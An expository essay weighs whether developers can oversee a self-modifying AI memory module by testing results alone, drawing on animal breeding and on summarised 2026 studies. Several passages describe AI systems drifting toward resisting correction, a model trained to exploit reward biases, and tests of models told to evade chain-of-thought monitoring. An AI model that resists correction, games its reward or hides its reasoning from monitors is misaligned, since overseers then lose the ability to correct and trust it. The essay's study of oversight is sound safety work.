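Animal breeding suggests that developers may be able to stay in charge by judging results alone. People bred dogs, sheep and pigeons for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was. *The selfish machine*, an essay on natural selection and AI, uses domestication to explain how the evolution of AI differs from evolution in nature. People guide the selection in both domestication and AI development. Darwin called such guided selection by breeders "methodical selection".

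Breeders can even predict their results without knowing which genes are involved. Their standard formula is

$$R = h^2 S$$

where $S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the flock's average, $h^2$ is the heritability of the trait, and $R$ is the expected gain in the next generation. If the average fleece weighs 4 kg, the chosen parents average 5 kg and the heritability is 0.4, the lambs should average 4.4 kg. Breeders estimate heritability by comparing relatives.

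The assistant's developers could work in the same way. The memory module could generate many learning rules, and the developers could keep those that lead to more correct answers without ever finding out why they work. The Darwin Gödel Machine found better coding agents by much the same method.

However, selection gives people control only over the traits they measure. Decades of breeding for milk yield made dairy cows less fertile, partly because some genes affect both traits. Breeders eventually noticed and began selecting for fertility too. But they had years between generations, and a cow that fails to conceive is easy to spot. A memory module might adopt several new rules a week, with side effects that are much harder to see.

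### Effects that a test misses

Some effects of a change appear only after its trial has ended. Suppose a new rule deletes any note that nobody has used for six months. It does well in a month-long trial because the planner has fewer irrelevant notes to misread. The harm appears the following year, when the user needs an insurance number that was in one of the deleted notes.

Other effects of a change appear in a different part of the system or outside it. If the module starts writing shorter notes, the planner might fill the gaps by asking the user more questions. The share of correct answers could go up while the user loses ten minutes a day.

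A test can also miss a harm because it is rare. Suppose a rule confuses two people with the same surname once in every 5,000 queries. The probability that a test of 1,000 independent queries contains no such mistake is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{5000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.82$$

The developers would need about 15,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and they would then have to recognise it as more serious than an ordinary error.

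Understanding can replace some of this testing. A developer who could read the six-month rule would probably think of the insurance number within minutes. A programmer who knew how people withdraw permissions might have found the flaw in the delegated-permission experiments by reading the edit. The breeder argument is therefore strongest where tests are easy to run and harm shows up quickly, and weakest where the only adequate test would take years.

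### What each power requires

Developers need different knowledge for each of the three powers, and none of the powers requires a complete explanation of the module.

| Power | What developers need to know | What they may not need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Set the measure | What users value, and how a module could score well without providing it | How the module works inside |
| Refuse a change | That the module has proposed it, what it could affect, and how the system performs with and without it | Why it works, if the tests cover the effects that matter |
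| Reverse a change | What it overwrote, which modules have adapted to it, and whether the old version still works with them | Why it did harm |

Refusing every change takes no knowledge, but it gives up every improvement. Whether a selective rule does better depends on how well it detects harm. Suppose that 10 of every 100 proposals are harmful and do 20 units of damage each, and the other 90 are each worth 1 unit. A test that catches half of the harmful changes and wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones gains 81 units and loses 100, so refusing everything would be better. If the test caught eight of the ten harmful changes, it would gain 81 and lose 40. Developers therefore need to know more before they accept any change when a bad one can do more damage.

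Reversing a change gets harder as other modules adapt to it. In the earlier example, restoring the old memory rule after the planner had adapted to the new note format would have left the assistant worse than it was before the change. The developers could also restore an old copy of the planner, but this would discard everything else the planner had learned since. Or they could write a converter from the new format to the old one, but then they would have to understand the new format.

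None of these options brings back notes the module has permanently deleted or messages the assistant has sent. Developers can prepare by keeping deleted notes for a year and saving compatible copies of every module. They could also stop the planner from adapting during a trial, which would make the change easy to undo but leave its longer-term effect untested.

### Judging concepts that a system has formed for itself

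Developers might try to supervise the module more closely by having a person grade its reasoning as well as its results. One obstacle is speed, because a person would have to grade 36,000 thoughts an hour for a system that had ten thoughts a second, and an AI might think many times faster than that.

Even if the system waited for each grade, developers would face a harder problem, because a system that keeps learning forms its own concepts. The memory module might sort its notes into 400 types it invented, and type 212 might contain a dentist's reminder, two apologies and some receipts from Leeds. Developers could list every note of this type and every number the module uses to recognise one, and still not know whether it makes sense to delete such notes after a month.

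One objection is that people don't have to read these concepts. The brain circuits that produce hunger and pain can't interpret a person's thoughts about mortgages, yet they influence what the person learns to do. On one theory, other circuits learn to use thoughts to predict things the simpler circuits can respond to, such as food or injury. Developers could train similar predictors for the assistant and judge their forecasts instead of type 212 itself. A forecast might be that a new rule will save the user two minutes a day but cause one extra missed appointment a year.

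This is a good reply to the claim that developers must understand every concept. But someone still has to list the consequences that matter, and a complete list may be too long to write. The predictors also learn from past cases, so their forecasts are least reliable when a new concept makes the module behave in ways the predictors have no data about. And once people have agreed that missed appointments are bad, software can grade the forecasts faster than a person can. People's role would then be to choose what to forecast and check whether the forecasts come true.

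### Can the module still learn from correction?

All of this assumes that when developers find a problem, they can teach the module to do better. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying system can lose the ability to learn from them while still performing well. They call a system teachable if, after any series of changes that its acceptance rule or an outside control permits, it can still take in new human information and use it in later decisions. Such information includes corrections, revised constraints and new goals.

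They describe three ways correction can become less effective. One is that a system may lose the concepts that a correction depends on. For example, the memory module might stop recording who sent each message, because that information rarely helps the planner. If the user later tells it not to store messages from their doctor, the module has no way to represent the instruction. It can delete messages that the user points out, but it can't apply the rule to new ones.

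A system may also become less sensitive to correction. Suppose the memory module learns from both task reward and user corrections, and each change it accepts cuts the weight on corrections by 20%. After ten changes the weight is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

of its original value, so the same correction has about a ninth of its former effect. The module still processes every correction, and its task performance may still be rising.

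Finally, the acceptance rule may come to reject changes that would make the system easier to correct, because they lower its current performance. Wang and colleagues suggest that a utility-maximising system could have an incentive to reject such changes, since corrections often interfere with what it is doing. This could happen even if the system were not hostile to people.

The argument builds on the theorem about bounded capacity described earlier. A system that can represent very complicated exceptions may fit 20 corrections as 20 special cases without changing how it treats anything else.

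The paper's experiment is much weaker than its argument. It compares two learners on the same artificial classification task. The first stops training at a fixed limit and the second continues, but their accuracy is almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The same set of corrections then raises accuracy on new correction data by 0.50 percentage points for the first learner and 0.44 for the second. The reported spread of each figure is between 0.3 and 0.4 points, so the difference could easily be noise. The second learner also just trained for longer, without rewriting how it learns. Wang and colleagues call this a toy example and don't claim it validates the idea for deployed systems. Better evidence comes from ordinary neural networks, which can gradually lose the ability to learn as they train on one task after another.

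One objection is that hard limits on what the system can do are safer than relying on it to learn. Wang and colleagues agree that such limits are necessary, but argue that the limits control only present behaviour and don't help when the rules or goals change. Another objection is that keeping a system teachable makes it perform worse. Wang and colleagues accept this loss of performance and compare it to a car's braking distance.

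One proposal is to also require that the new version remain sufficiently responsive to correction before a change is accepted. Developers could give the same 50 corrections to copies of the old and new memory modules, then test each copy in 100 similar situations. If the corrections prevent 30 mistakes in the old module but only 12 in the new one, developers should refuse the change. This check belongs in the fixed layer.

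The test would also help a developer who works like a breeder, because it doesn't require explaining why the new module learns less. But it covers only the kinds of correction that the developers thought to include.

### Human review at one firm

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well people keep up with changes made by AI. It stud ​ies a software company whose technology chief decided in June 2025 to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The data cover 196,212 pull requests (proposals to change shared code) made by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

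| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 100 (index) | 310 |
| Number of people reviewing | 100 (index) | 150 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. If the starting figures all describe the same period, then 11 of every 100 original pull requests had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many as at the start. People were commenting on more pull requests than before, about 65 compared with 39, but the amount of code had grown faster.

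He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones dropped slightly, and after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. However, these measures don't detect faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that has become hard to maintain, so they are particularly weak evidence about the late effects that matter most here.

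The study measures whether people looked at the code, not whether they understood it. A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully for an hour, or may comment only on a variable's name. The AI also wrote the company's products rather than rewriting its own learning rule. Still, the study shows how quickly developers can come to rely on tests and automated checks instead of close review when changes become easy to produce.

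### Reading concepts that a model doesn't put into words

If people can't read every change, they might inspect the system that makes the changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool for this. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The lens estimates which words a layer's activations make the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

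To do this, the researchers calculated how small changes in one layer's activations affect the last layer's, and averaged the result over 1,000 pieces of text:

$$J_\ell = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Multiplying the current activations by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into words in the model's usual way gives a ranked list of words.

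The results are encouraging for auditing models. In six test scenarios, the list included the model's assessments of its situation that didn't appear in its answer, such as that the scenario was fake. For a model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in its scoring system, the list included the words "reward" and "bias" even on ordinary prompts.

The researchers also tested whether these concepts affect what the model does. They gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. In another task, the model used the length of a line to decide where to break it, although no number appeared in the readings.

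So the lens shows only some of the important information behind a model's behaviour. In the layers where it works best, typically about 25 of its word representations are active at once. Beyond what random directions would explain, they account for at most 10% of the variation in activations. That figure doesn't measure how much of the model developers understand, because a small part of the activity may carry much of the model's deliberate reasoning. The basic lens can also name only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. A concept like the memory module's type 212 might show up as an odd mixture of words or not at all. The researchers don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model's alignment.

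### Written reasoning that became harder to monitor

Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text that many models write while working through a problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes the model's safety documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease". The article also notes that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

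OpenAI based this finding largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. These tests measure what the model can do when instructed, which may differ from what it tends to do in normal use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, and OpenAI considers it better aligned.

Both findings could be correct, since a system can behave better while becoming harder to check. But if the simulation's flags relied partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop in flags could have occurred because the model became harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.

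### The case for optimism and the case for concern

Optimists can point out that developers have never needed to understand everything they control, and that their checking tools are improving. The Jacobian lens takes little compute to run and produces readable words. It also helped researchers change a model and find out why the change worked. They trained the model to mention ethical principles if someone interrupted it to ask for its reflections. Its average dishonesty score on a set of coding transcripts then fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody interrupted it during the test. When the researchers removed the internal representations of ethical concepts that the training had added, the score rose to 0.22. Tools like this could eventually let developers judge a new learning rule by more than its results.

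AI can also help check changes. By the end of the study, automated review covered far more of the company's code than human review did. But He and colleagues point out that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. If the same language model writes and reviews a change, it may miss the same problem both times. Developers would also need a way to judge changes to the reviewer.

More concerned observers emphasise the pressure to accept systems that are harder to inspect. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' reactions to Astra's looped design, in which the model passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly. The experts worried mainly that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former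 OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

Such a standard would slow development, and the software company's figures give a rough idea of how much. Given the comments its reviewers actually wrote, the company could have kept the share of pull requests with a human comment at 39% only by limiting itself to about 167 pull requests for every 100 it had before, instead of 310, which means giving up about two-thirds of the increase. Developers of a self-modifying memory module could likewise accept only as many changes as they can examine, but a competitor that relied on tests alone could accept many more.
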